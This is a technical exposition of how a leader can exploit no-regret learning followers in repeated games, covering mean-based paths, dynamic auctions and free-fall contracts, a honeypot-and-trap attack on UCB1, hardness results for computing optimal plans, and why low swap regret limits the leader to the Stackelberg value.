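In the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls a long way behind. After the switch to Bottom, the follower keeps playing Left for about 50 rounds, until that lead disappears. It then plays Right for about 450 rounds, each worth 2 to the leader. Mid is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but it needs all 500 rounds to make up its losses from the first half. The leader earns about 900 in total, an average of 0.9 a round.

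The follower ends with a total of about 0. Playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid every time it played Right, and a rule that keeps swap regret low would have prevented this shortfall.

The follower in the table switches as soon as another action takes the lead. A follower using multiplicative weights switches gradually, which makes the plan less profitable in a short game. If the follower sets its learning rate for 1,000 rounds as Hartline recommends, Left's lead of 50 points makes it play Left only about 69 percent of the time by round 500. The leader loses 2 whenever it plays Top and the follower plays anything but Left. The leader's average payoff for the whole game is about 0.26, still above the Stackelberg value. With 100,000 rounds divided in the same way, the average rises to about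 0.80.

The 0.1 payoff draws the follower to Left, where the leader loses nothing while it plays Top. If we replace it with a smaller payoff ε, the follower leaves Left sooner after the switch, and the leader's average approaches 1 − ε in a long enough game. Deng and colleagues set ε to √γ, where γ is the tolerance in the definition of a mean-based rule. Left then gets clearly ahead of Right after a fraction √γ of the rounds, and both this fraction and ε shrink to zero as T grows.

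### The leader's plan as a path

Deng and colleagues represent a mean-based follower's state as a point whose coordinates are its running totals, one for each follower action. The space of possible states divides into regions according to which action has the highest total. The leader's actions move the point, and the region it is in determines what the follower does.

A plan is then a list of pairs $(x_i,t_i)$, in which the leader plays the mixed strategy $x_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the rounds. If we measure the totals as a fraction of T, the state starts at $P_0=0$ and moves according to

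$$P_i=P_{i-1}+t_i\,B^{\mathsf T}x_i,$$

where $B^{\mathsf T}x_i$ lists what each follower action earns against $x_i$. If a step crosses from one region to another, we cut it in two at the boundary. The follower then plays a single action $j_i$ during each step, and the leader's average payoff is

$$U=\sum_i t_i\sum_a x_{i,a}A_{a j_i}.$$

Let U\* be the highest average payoff that any path can reach or approach. By Theorem 9, for any ε > 0, a leader who fixes its plan in advance can earn at least (U\* − ε)T − o(T) against every mean-based follower. This holds even when the leader plays mixed strategies, because their randomness changes the totals by little more than √T.

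By the same theorem, no plan fixed in advance can guarantee more than U\* per round against all mean-based followers. The proof uses a follower who, when several actions have nearly equal totals, chooses the one that is worst for the leader. A leader who knows the follower's exact rule may therefore be able to earn more than U\*.

Deng and colleagues simplify the search for a good path in several ways. One is to drop a coordinate, since only the differences between totals matter. In the Top-then-Bottom game, we can track just the leads of Left and Mid over Right. Each round of Top changes these leads by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom by (−1, 1). The 1,000-round plan starts at (0, 0), goes to (50, −500), crosses into Right's region at (0, −450), and ends at (−450, 0), where Mid is about to take over.

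Consecutive steps in the same region can also be merged, because the leader's payoff there depends only on how often it plays each action. The first 550 rounds, with 500 of Top and 50 of Bottom, are equivalent to 550 rounds of a strategy that plays Top 10/11 of the time. That path runs exactly along the boundary between Left and Right, so the leader has to shift it slightly to make sure the follower plays Left.

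Doubling all the totals doesn't change which one is highest. So if a profitable path ends at a scaled-up version of its starting point, the leader can repeat it from there on a larger scale.

These observations led Deng and colleagues to conjecture that, when the follower has n actions, the leader can always reach U\* with one of two simple kinds of path. The first starts at the origin and has at most n steps, each in a different region. The second leads from some point P to λP in at most n steps, with λ ≥ 1, and the leader repeats it.

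Such a result would make the search much smaller. Once we choose the order in which a path from the origin visits the regions, finding the best path is a linear program. With three follower actions, there are only 15 possible orders. The boat's 300-night plan, which earned 2.33 a night, passes through the region where the smuggler runs south and then the one where he stays in port. No other path that visits each region at most once does better.

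*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) described the general problem of optimising against a mean-based follower as open, but proved that short paths are enough for a family of contracts. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026) proves that even a near-best path can be hard to compute. Neither its survey of related work nor its list of open questions mentions a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample.

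### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues work through a repeated sale in which the buyer's value for the item changes from round to round. In half of all rounds, on average, the item is worth 1/4 to him. The other rounds are split equally between a value of 1/2 and a value of 1. A seller who sets one fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this.

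Suppose the seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which gets him nothing, or 1, which always gets him the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the next 600. The buyer uses a mean-based rule and keeps separate totals for each of his three values.

When the item is worth 1 to the buyer, he never loses by bidding 1, so he always bids 1. When it is worth 1/2, he gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second, so his total gain from bidding 1 falls to zero only at the end. When it is worth 1/4, he gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so he stops buying after round 800.

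The seller earns 200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the buyer purchases every time. It earns another 200 over the last 400 rounds, when he purchases half the time. Its total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would bring.

The seller can do better by offering more bids, each with its own free period and expensive period. Braverman and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that with enough bids, the seller can take nearly the whole value of the item in every round, which is 600 in this example. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, since the same auction works for any distribution.

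The auction is strange because the buyer has to be willing to bid more than the item is worth to him. If he never does, the seller can accept a bid of 1/2 in every round but a bid of 1/4 only after round 400, charging him whatever he bids. When the item is worth 1/4, he buys it only in the last 800 rounds. When it is worth 1/2, he pays 1/2 at first and switches to 1/4 as soon as he can (a price slightly below 1/2 would ensure that he buys at the start).

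When the item is worth 1, however, he keeps paying 1/2 until the end. The lower bid would save him money from round 401, but it would have earned him nothing in the first 400 rounds, and its total catches up only in the last round. The seller earns 100 from rounds with the lowest value, 100 from those with the middle value, and 150 from those with the highest, for a total of 350.

Braverman and colleagues use a linear program to find the most a seller can earn from a buyer who never overbids, and for this example it is again 350. The best auction in general is a pay-your-bid auction whose minimum price falls over time. In some markets it earns many times as much as the best fixed price, but only a small fraction of what the item is worth to the buyer.

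The buyer keeps paying 1/2 when 1/4 would do. Braverman and colleagues argue that this seems foolish only because we know the seller's plan. A buyer who sees a run of unusual prices can't tell whether they are a lasting change or an anomaly, and many standard algorithms give old and new rounds equal weight.

### Paying a worker who learns

Guruganesh and colleagues apply the same idea to contracts. An employer can see whether a project succeeds, but not how hard the worker tries. Success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays the worker a share α of that value.

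| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The worker chooses moderate effort if α is between 1/3 and 2/3, and high effort if it is above 2/3. If the worker breaks ties in the employer's favour, the employer's best fixed contract pays either 1/3 or 2/3. Either contract earns the employer 1/3 per round.

If the worker uses a mean-based rule, the employer can offer slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the job and nothing for the second. During the first half, the worker makes a high effort and the employer earns about 1/3 per round. By the end of that half, the totals for high and moderate effort are almost equal, at about T/12 each. Once the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the worker soon drops to moderate effort. The total for moderate effort takes the whole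 second half to fall to zero, and until then the employer earns 1/2 per round and pays nothing. The employer averages 5/12 per round over the whole job, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, when success and failure are the only outcomes, no other plan does better against a mean-based worker. The proof relies on the order of the best-response regions, since the worker moves down one level of effort at a time as the average pay falls. If a plan sends him back up, the employer can replace it with one that doesn't and still earn at least as much. The path therefore visits each region at most once, as the conjecture would suggest. With more possible outcomes, free-fall contracts remain optimal if the employer can only scale all the payments together, but not always if it can change them separately.

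The worker in this example ends with nothing, but a worker can also gain from the employer's dynamic plan. Suppose a project succeeds 30 percent of the time with no effort, 50 percent of the time with an effort that costs 0.1, and always with an effort that costs 0.475. The best fixed contract pays nothing, so over 300 rounds the employer earns 90 and the worker earns 0. Against a mean-based worker, the employer can instead pay just over 0.75 a round for 200 rounds and nothing for the last 100. Over all 300 rounds, the employer earns about 100 and the worker about 45. The worker keeps making an effort without pay at the end, but only because the employer paid him well earlier. Guruganesh and colleagues show that such cases aren't rare, and that there is no limit to how many times better off both sides can be.

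The employer also has to know when the job will end. In the first example, the worker makes no effort after round T. If the employer continues to pay nothing, its average earnings per round fall back to 1/3 by round 1.25T. It can return to paying 1/3, but the longer the job then lasts, the less the extra T/12 it earned adds to its average.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose the employer knows only that the job will last between $T_0$ and $\gamma T_0$ rounds. For any percentage gain over the best fixed contract, there is a $\gamma$ large enough that no plan can guarantee that gain for every possible length. Some gain is possible for any given $\gamma$, but it shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. The plan in the Top-then-Bottom game also depends on the horizon. If the leader kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the follower would switch to Mid, and the leader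 would lose its 900 points in another 450 rounds.

### Followers that learn only from what they try

The follower in *Optimism as a Vulnerability* sees only the payoff of the action it has just chosen. Its rule, UCB1, gives each action j an index

$$\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{k_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the average payoff from the $k_j$ times the follower has tried j, and c sets how much it explores. It plays the action with the highest index. UCB1 has low regret when each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but because it is deterministic, it has no such guarantee against a leader who changes its play.

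The leader first chooses a target action and gives the follower high payoffs for playing it, in what the paper calls a honeypot phase. It then switches to a trap, a strategy under which the target gives the follower a lower payoff than some other action but gives the leader more than V. The follower's record of the other actions doesn't change while it isn't trying them, so it has no direct evidence that one of them has become better, although its bonus for exploring them slowly grows.

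The paper's Theorem 5 gives the honeypot length needed to put the target's index ahead of all the others. Theorem 6 then gives the exact length of the trap when payoffs contain no noise. Suppose the follower has tried the target K times for a total payoff of M, and each trap round pays it ρ. It leaves after the first q trap rounds for which

$$\frac{M+\rho q}{K+q}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{K+q}}\ \le\ \max_{j}\left[\hat\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{k_j}}\right],$$

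where the maximum is over the other actions. The left side falls as poor payoffs dilute the good ones, while the right side rises with t.

By Theorem 7, the leader earns more than V per round overall if

$$\Delta\,(L-V)>\tau\,(V-H),$$

where the trap lasts Δ rounds and pays the leader L in each, and the τ rounds before it pay at least H each. The theorem assumes that the leader earns V in every round after the follower leaves the trap. A long trap and a short honeypot would make the gain grow in proportion to T, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a game allows this.

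The paper tests the idea in a small game over 200,000 rounds, with c = 0.2.

| | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|
| **Honeypot** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Trap** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader started the trap after 1,002 rounds, and the follower stayed with the target for another 3,526 rounds. The follower had tried the other action only once, at the start, and had earned nothing from it. The leader then returned to its Stackelberg strategy and finished with 150,188 points, compared with 95,009 for a leader who had played that strategy throughout. When the leader kept the trap going instead, it earned only 4,950 points.

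The reported gain of about 55,000 points is misleading, because the comparison leader earned far less than the Stackelberg value. The best announced strategy plays the honeypot action with probability 1/11 and earns 10/11 per round if the follower chooses the target. That is about 181,818 points over the whole game, more than the deceptive leader earned. But both actions give the follower exactly 0.5 against this strategy, so the rewards don't steer UCB1 toward the target. This probably explains why the comparison leader earned only about half the Stackelberg value.

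Making the target slightly better for the follower than the other action would solve the problem. If the leader plays the honeypot action 12 percent of the time, the follower earns 0.516 from the target and 0.484 from the other action. According to the index formula, the follower would then try the other action only about 500 times in 200,000 rounds. The leader would earn about 175,000 points with a fixed strategy and no deception. The deceptive leader earned most of its points after the trap had ended, probably because the honeypot had given the target a better record, which broke the tie.

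The run also fails the condition in Theorem 7. The leader gained about 320 points relative to V during the trap but lost about 910 in the rounds before it. A honeypot of only 20 rounds would meet the condition, since the follower would stay in the trap for about 457 rounds. But the leader would gain only about 21 points over V, provided it earned the full V afterwards. If it can do this just once, the gain per round shrinks to zero as T grows, so the experiment doesn't establish that UCB1 is manipulable.

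The other simulations give little more support. In randomly generated games with ten actions for each player, the follower left the trap after about two rounds, and the deceptive leader averaged 2,107 points compared with 9,897 for the Stackelberg leader. In simulated security games, the two leaders had almost the same score, at 3,058 and 3,048. With a test for sudden drops in payoff, the follower in the small game left the trap after three rounds.

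## Computing the leader's plan and learning what it requires

A leader can find its best fixed strategy with a few linear programs, but a plan that changes over time is harder to compute. A follower using multiplicative weights or fictitious play responds only to its running totals, which depend on how often the leader has taken each action, not on the order. Over 300 nights the coastguard boat has $2^{300}$ possible patrol sequences, but only 45,150 combinations of the current night and the number of northern patrols so far. A computer can almost instantly work backwards from the last night, recording the most the boat can still earn from each combination.

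This method, called dynamic programming, becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. A leader with ten actions can reach about $3\times10^{21}$ different combinations of action counts after 1,000 rounds. The leader then needs a faster method, and whether one exists depends on the kind of game.

### Shortcuts in zero-sum games

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, found an exact solution for zero-sum games against replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The follower plays action j with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U_j(t)}$, where η is its learning rate. Let W(t) be the sum of these weights over all n follower actions. Since the follower loses whatever the leader gains, the derivative of ln W(t) is −η times the leader's current payoff. The leader's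 total payoff is therefore

$$\frac{\ln W(0)-\ln W(T)}{\eta}=\frac1\eta\Big[\ln n-\ln\sum_j e^{-\eta T\sum_i \bar x_iA_{ij}}\Big],$$

where $\bar x$ is the leader's average strategy over the whole game. Two plans with the same average earn the same total, so the leader can simply play $\bar x$ throughout. Finding the best $\bar x$ is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly because it has no misleading local optima.

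The leader earns between TV and TV + (ln n)/η. Anything above TV comes from the time the follower takes to give up its bad actions. In the 2×3 zero-sum game from earlier, an even split earns the leader 0.5 against responses 1 and 2, and 1 against response 3. The follower starts by playing each response a third of the time and gradually abandons response 3. With η = 0.1, the leader earns about 4 points more than TV in total, however long the game lasts.

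In a long game, a strategy that secures V and has k best responses among the follower's n actions earns about ln(n/k)/η extra, so the leader should choose one with as few best responses as possible. In one version of an example from Assos and colleagues, the follower has 13 actions. They recommend that the leader split evenly between two actions and count one best response to this strategy, but their payoff table shows three, so the gain is about 1.47/η. If the leader mixes this strategy with an even split over its other ten actions, only one best response remains and the gain rises to about 2.56/η.

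The leader can also exploit delay in ordinary multiplicative weights, because the follower updates only once per round. In matching pennies, the leader wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose it alternates between heads and tails. When the follower's totals are equal, it plays each side half the time and the leader earns 0 on average. The follower then leans towards the side that would have beaten the leader's last move, and the leader switches to match it. With η = 0.1, the follower leans 55 to 45, so the leader earns about 0.1 every second round.

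If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this delay can add at most ηT/2 to what the best plan earns in continuous time. The leader's total gain over TV is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

A lower learning rate $\eta$ increases the follower's loss from the first term and reduces its loss from the second. The follower minimises the sum by setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln n/T}$, which limits the leader's gain to $\sqrt{2T\ln n}$. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 37 points, or less than 0.04 per round.

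*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* analyses an even simpler rule for a leader that can predict the follower's current probabilities. In each round, the leader plays the single action that earns the most against those probabilities. This rule earns at least V in every round, and no plan can earn more than TV plus the follower's regret bound over T rounds. Against any no-regret follower, the average difference per round between this rule and the best plan therefore approaches zero as T grows.

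### The best plan against Hedge in a two-by-two game

The simple rule can still fall short over a finite horizon. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) studies zero-sum games in which each player has two actions and the follower uses multiplicative weights (Hedge). In one of its examples, the leader's payoffs are as follows.

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
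| **Left** | 1 | −1 |
| **Right** | 0 | 3 |

The value of the game is 0.6, which the leader secures by playing Left 60 percent of the time. Up gains 3 points on Down whenever the leader plays Right and loses 2 whenever the leader plays Left, so the leader only needs to track Up's lead over Down. Guo and Mu set the horizon to 700 rounds and η to about 0.089. A leader that always takes the best immediate payoff soon settles into a five-round cycle.

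| Up's lead | Chance of Up | Leader plays | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 77.7% | Right | 0.670 |
| 17 | 82.0% | Left | 0.639 |
| 15 | 79.2% | Right | 0.625 |
| 18 | 83.2% | Left | 0.665 |
| 16 | 80.6% | Left | 0.612 |

The leader averages 0.642 per round. It still plays Left 60 percent of the time, so its whole gain over 0.6 comes from timing.

Guo and Mu prove that the best plan also repeats with a period of five, except for a stretch at the end that becomes negligible as T grows. Their proof covers games with rational payoffs in which neither player has an action that is always better than the other. A better plan than the one in the table keeps Up's lead between −2 and 2, so that the follower stays close to an even split. The same payoff formulas give this plan an average of 0.667, which adds about 17 points over 700 rounds. The follower's probabilities change most from one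 round to the next when it is nearly undecided, so its delay hurts it most then. The leader has to pass up some immediate profit to keep the follower undecided, but it can collect that profit at the end, when what the follower learns no longer matters.

### Games that encode hard puzzles

Outside zero-sum games, the follower's totals no longer track the leader's payoff, so the shortcut for replicator dynamics fails. Several papers show that a general replacement is very unlikely. They construct games in which a leader that played well enough would solve an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. This belief is roughly the conjecture P ≠ NP.

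Assos and colleagues' 2024 paper does this for a follower that uses fictitious play. The leader chooses one pure action per round, and the benchmark is the best sequence of these actions. The underlying problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits every town exactly once.

The leader's actions are the roads, and the follower's include the towns and an alarm for each town. The leader earns 1 when it plays a road that leaves the follower's current town, and nothing when the follower plays an alarm. Playing a road adds 1 to the total of the town it leads to and subtracts 4 from the total of the town it leaves, or only 0.1 if that is the starting town. It also adds 0.85 to the total of the alarm for the town it leaves.

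With three towns and the roads 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1, the totals develop like this.

| After the leader plays | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Highest alarm | Follower's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | Town 2 |
| 2→3 | −0.1 | −3 | 1 | 0.85 | Town 3 |
| 3→1 | 0.9 | −3 | −3 | 0.85 | Town 1 |

The follower starts at town 1 because of how it breaks ties, and the leader earns 4 points in four rounds. If there were also a road from 2 to 1 and the leader took it in the second round, the leader would have to leave town 1 again in the third. The alarm for town 1 would then be 1.7, and the leader would earn nothing in the fourth round. In general, the leader can earn a point in every round only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

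This rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that gets within a fraction ε of the best total in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε, because with ε a little below 1/T it could distinguish a total of T from one of T − 1. But a leader that misses the best total by one point loses very little. Assos and colleagues left open whether a fast method could get within o(T) of the best total, and whether followers with a no-regret guarantee are also hard to plan against.

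Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) answered the second question for multiplicative weights in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time method can always find a pure sequence within cT of the best one. The loss per round therefore doesn't vanish, even against very slow learners with η as small as $T^{-0.99}$.

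The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which each road has a weight of 1 or 2 and the goal is the heaviest round trip. Because the follower learns slowly, the leader has to play each road k times before moving on. The leader earns a road's weight when the follower plays that road while the leader plays the next one. Each town's alarm starts k points behind but gains 2 points per visit, compared with 1 for a road. If the leader enters or leaves a town much more than k times, the alarm overtakes the roads and the leader earns almost nothing from then on. An ordinary follower starts with all its totals at zero, so the final version of the game adds a preparatory action that the leader has to play for most of the game to create these starting positions.

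The loss grows with T, but it may be small. In the version with given starting totals, the proof rules out a fast method that guarantees more than about 99.9 percent of the best payoff, but not one that guarantees 99 percent.

### Any mean-based follower, even if the leader can mix

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026) extends the linear loss to every deterministic mean-based rule whose tolerance γ shrinks fast enough as T grows. "Deterministic" here means that the record fixes the follower's probabilities. The leader may know the rule in advance and play a mixed strategy in every round, but the benchmark is still the best pure sequence. Fictitious play satisfies the condition, so the theorem also answers the question about o(T) that the 2024 paper left open.

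The underlying problem is to find a large independent set, such as the largest group of guests in which no two have quarrelled. The leader has one setup action, plus an invitation action and a harvest action for each guest. The follower has a reward action and an alarm action for each guest, plus another alarm action for each pair who have quarrelled. The leader earns 1 only when it harvests a guest while the follower plays that guest's reward action.

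Suppose there are three guests, A, B and C, and B has quarrelled with the other two. The leader starts with 300 rounds of setup, which put every reward action at −100 and every alarm at −150. It then invites A for 150 rounds, which raises A's reward action to 50 and A's alarm to 0. Each harvest lowers the reward action by 1, so the leader can harvest A about 50 times before the follower stops playing that action. It can then do the same with C. If it invites B next instead of C, the alarm for A and B rises to 150 while B's reward action reaches only 50, so the follower plays the alarm and the leader earns nothing from B.

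The proof shows that even a leader that can mix can't gain much by inviting every guest a little at a time. To earn a substantial reward from a guest, the leader has to bring that guest's invitations close to a level set by the amount of setup so far. Invitations to anyone who has quarrelled with that guest must then stay at or below about half that level. The guests whose invitations are close to the level therefore form a compatible group, even when the counts are fractional, and the size of the largest such group limits the leader's total payoff.

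The paper states this result as a fixed loss per round, but its bounds also imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 30 percent of the best payoff in these games.

### What the leader can still compute

These are worst-case results, and the games in all three proofs grow with the horizon T. In the 2024 construction, the follower has about twice as many actions as there are rounds. The later papers need far fewer actions, but the number still has to grow as some power of T. If the game stays the same while T grows, dynamic programming takes polynomial time against a follower whose response depends only on its totals. These theorems therefore don't show that it is hard to plan against the smuggler with three options.

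In a larger game, the leader can look for a profitable plan rather than the best one. It can solve the linear programs described earlier, one for each order in which a plan might visit the best-response regions without repeats. If the follower has six actions, there are 1,956 programs, which are easy to solve. With ten actions there are almost ten million, and with 15 there are about 3.6 trillion. Deng and colleagues' conjecture about short paths is unproved, so this search could miss the best plan, but any plan it finds that is worth more than V is still profitable. The falling minimum prices and free-fall contracts described earlier are also easy to compute.

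We also don't know how common hard games are. The constructions in the 2026 paper rely on exact payoffs. Random changes of up to τ in each of the follower's payoffs could shift the follower's totals by up to τT, and the paper does not establish how large these changes must be before fast planning becomes possible. Assos and colleagues (2025) ask whether a method's running time could be exponential only in the smaller of the two players' action counts. Such a method would make games tractable when one player has few actions, such as a leader with five actions facing a follower with thousands.

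A follower therefore shouldn't count on the leader's problem being too hard to solve. The theorems show only that no fast method works well in every game, and one may still work well in the game the follower is playing.

### When the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs

All these methods require the leader to know the follower's learning algorithm and payoffs. Guo and Mu suggest that a leader unsure of the algorithm could try to identify it first. A mistake about payoffs can greatly reduce the leader's total because its effects accumulate over the rounds. In the Top-then-Bottom game, suppose the leader believes that Left gives the follower 0.1 against Top, but it actually gives −0.1. The follower then plays Right from the second round on. The leader loses about 1,000 points in the first half, regains them in the second, and ends with roughly 0 instead of 900.

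The leader could try to learn the follower's payoffs by testing how it responds to different strategies. This is slow with a mean-based follower, because the follower responds to the average of the whole history. Suppose the boat has gone north on half of all nights, and the leader wants to see how the smuggler responds to 30 percent. After 300 nights, the boat has to patrol the south for 200 nights in a row to bring the average down. After 3,000 nights, it has to do so for 2,000. Each trip from 50 percent to 30 percent and back multiplies the length of the history by 7/3, so ten such trips would turn 30 nights into more than 140,000.

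Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, cite a result by Brown and colleagues that even getting close to V in this setting can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of follower actions. They therefore set the leader an easier target, a strategy that small changes can't improve much. A strategy x is an (ε, δ)-approximate local Stackelberg strategy if no strategy within distance δ of x would earn the leader more than εδ extra, assuming the follower best-responds to each. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities.

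The algorithm moves the average only in small steps. It finds the best point in the current best-response region, then searches for neighbouring regions that would be better for the leader. Some of these may be so thin that random probing would almost never hit them. The algorithm therefore looks for regions one at a time and confines each new search to where the regions already found meet.

For any fixed ε, the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game. It is exponential in 1/ε, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence. Halving ε therefore roughly squares the exponential factor in the number of rounds. The guarantee also requires the follower's payoffs to be free of certain coincidences, such as too many regions nearly meeting at one point. Small random changes to the payoffs make such coincidences unlikely.

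A local optimum can be worth less than V. Let p be the share of nights the boat goes north. Suppose p starts at 80 percent, to which the smuggler responds by running south, and the boat gradually lowers it. The boat's payoff rises until p reaches 2/3, where it earns 5/3 a night if the smuggler breaks ties in its favor. Just below 2/3, the smuggler stays in port and the payoff drops to about 1, so a boat that makes only small changes would stop at 2/3. To find the Stackelberg value of 2 at p = 1/3, it would have to keep lowering p and accept less than 5/3 until p had fallen to 4/9.

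In standard security games, though, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every local optimum gives the leader the same payoff as the global one. The defender's payoff in those games depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is protected. The boat's game is different because northern patrols burn extra fuel even if the smuggler stays home.

A leader that has some idea of the follower's payoffs may be able to choose well without any experiments. Suppose the boat knows that the smuggler loses either 4 or 3 from a seizure in the north. Going north on a third of nights earns the boat 2 a night if the loss is 4 but −3 if it is 3, while going north on 40 percent of nights earns 1.8 in both cases, with ties broken in the boat's favour. The riskier schedule is better only if the boat thinks there is less than a 4 percent chance that the loss is 3. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues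 cite work by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider on learning with Bayesian knowledge about an opponent.

The leader's experiments also depend on the follower responding honestly. A mean-based follower does this automatically, since it plays whatever has worked best so far. A follower that knows the boat is testing it could run north at a loss for a while, so that the boat overestimates how much patrolling it takes to keep the follower in port. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a leader may be unable to get close to V when the follower is strategic in this way or when its responses are noisy.

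## Choosing a learning rule that cannot be steered

After 1,000 rounds of the Top-then-Bottom game, a follower that always plays the action with the highest total so far has no regret. Yet the leader has earned 0.9 a round, even though the game's Stackelberg value is 0. To see what the follower lost, we can group the rounds by the action it played and calculate what each other action would have earned in each group.

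| Follower's action | Leader's actions in those rounds | Left | Mid | Right | Gain from the best swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (550 rounds) | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| Right (450 rounds) | 450 Bottom | −450 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

Ordinary regret measures the gain from the best single replacement action across both rows combined. Mid loses 450 in the first row and gains 450 in the second, so its net gain is 0. Swap regret uses the best replacement for each row separately, so it is 0 + 450 = 450.

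Suppose the follower's rule instead keeps its swap regret below some number R. Let b be the number of times the follower plays Right against Bottom, and a the number of times it plays Right against Top. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained the follower b − a, so b − a is at most R. The leader earns a total of 2(b − a) from the rounds where the follower plays Right, nothing when the follower plays Left, and −2 each time it plays Mid. The leader's total is therefore at most 2R, whatever it plays and in whatever order. If the follower never played Right in the first half, it can play Right at most R times in the second. It must also stop playing Left soon after Left's lead disappears, so it plays Mid for most of the second half, and the leader loses 2 in each of those rounds.

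### Why low swap regret holds the leader to V

In their Theorem 6, Deng and colleagues prove that a leader facing a follower with no swap regret earns at most VT + o(T) in any game. The proof uses the same grouping. Let $n_j$ be the number of rounds in which the follower plays j, and let $x^j$ be the frequencies of the leader's actions in those rounds. The follower's average shortfall in that group is

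$$\varepsilon_j=\max_k\sum_i x^j_i\,(B_{ik}-B_{ij}),$$

and its swap regret is $\sum_j n_j\varepsilon_j$.

If every shortfall is zero, then j is a best response to $x^j$ in every group. By the definition of V, the leader then earns at most V per round in each group. Its overall payoff per round is an average of its payoffs in the groups, so it is also at most V, even if the leader plays differently in different groups.

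Real followers have small but nonzero shortfalls. Deng and colleagues handle this by defining δ as the smallest positive shortfall in any group. A follower with swap regret R can then spend at most R/δ rounds in groups where it isn't best-responding. But δ depends on how the game was played, and if it shrinks quickly enough as T grows, R/δ is no longer small compared with T.

We can avoid this problem by going back to the leader's linear programs. The program for action j finds the leader's best strategy among those to which j is a best response. If we relax its constraints to allow a shortfall of ε, its value becomes

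$$V_j(\varepsilon)=\max_x\ \sum_i x_iA_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i(B_{ik}-B_{ij})\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }k,$$

where x is still a probability distribution. The question is how quickly this value can rise with ε.

Under Deng and colleagues' assumption that no follower action is weakly dominated, there is some strategy $x'$ against which j beats every other action by at least κ > 0. Take any x that meets the relaxed constraints and mix it with $x'$, giving $x'$ a weight of ε/(ε + κ). This is just enough to make j a best response to the mixture, so the mixture earns the leader at most V. Rearranging gives

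$$\sum_i x_iA_{ij}\ \le\ V+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(V-\sum_i x'_iA_{ij}\Big).$$

Let C be the largest value of $(V-\sum_i x'_iA_{ij})/\kappa$ for any follower action. Applying the inequality to each group and adding up, we get

$$\text{leader's average payoff}\ \le\ V+C\cdot\frac{\text{swap regret}}{T}.$$

C depends on the game but not on T or on how the leader plays. If the follower randomises, the same argument works with probabilities in place of counts. In the Top-then-Bottom game, C can be 2, which matches the direct calculation.

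For the coastguard boat, C is 1.5. The boat's 300-night plan earned 100 points more than the Stackelberg value would have given it. The smuggler's swap regret was 300, so the bound on the boat's gain was 450. All of the actual gain came from the 150 nights the smuggler spent in port. On each of those nights, he earned 2 points less than he could have, and the boat earned 3 instead of 2.

C is large when some best-response region is so thin that its action is never much better than the next-best action. In such a game, even a follower with low swap regret can lose a lot before the guarantee starts to help.

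### Games where ordinary regret is enough

A follower with only two actions doesn't need a special rule, because its swap regret is at most twice its ordinary regret. It can replace its first action with its second, replace its second with its first, or exchange the two. Exchanging them gains the sum of what the two replacements gain, and neither replacement can gain more than the follower's ordinary regret. This is the proof of Deng and colleagues' Theorem 7, and it applies to the attacker with two targets and the pedestrian who waits or crosses, provided they use a no-regret rule.

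Fictitious play and UCB1 are both manipulable because they are deterministic. In matching pennies, a leader that knows the follower uses one of these rules can compute the follower's next move and match it every time. The leader then earns 1 per round, which is more than the game's Stackelberg value of 0.

Ordinary regret is also enough in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number c. Let $\bar x$ be the leader's average strategy over the whole game. A follower with total regret R earns an average of at least $\max_j\sum_i\bar x_iB_{ij}-R/T$. The leader gets the rest of c, which is at most

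$$\min_j\sum_i\bar x_iA_{ij}+\frac RT\ \le\ V+\frac RT.$$

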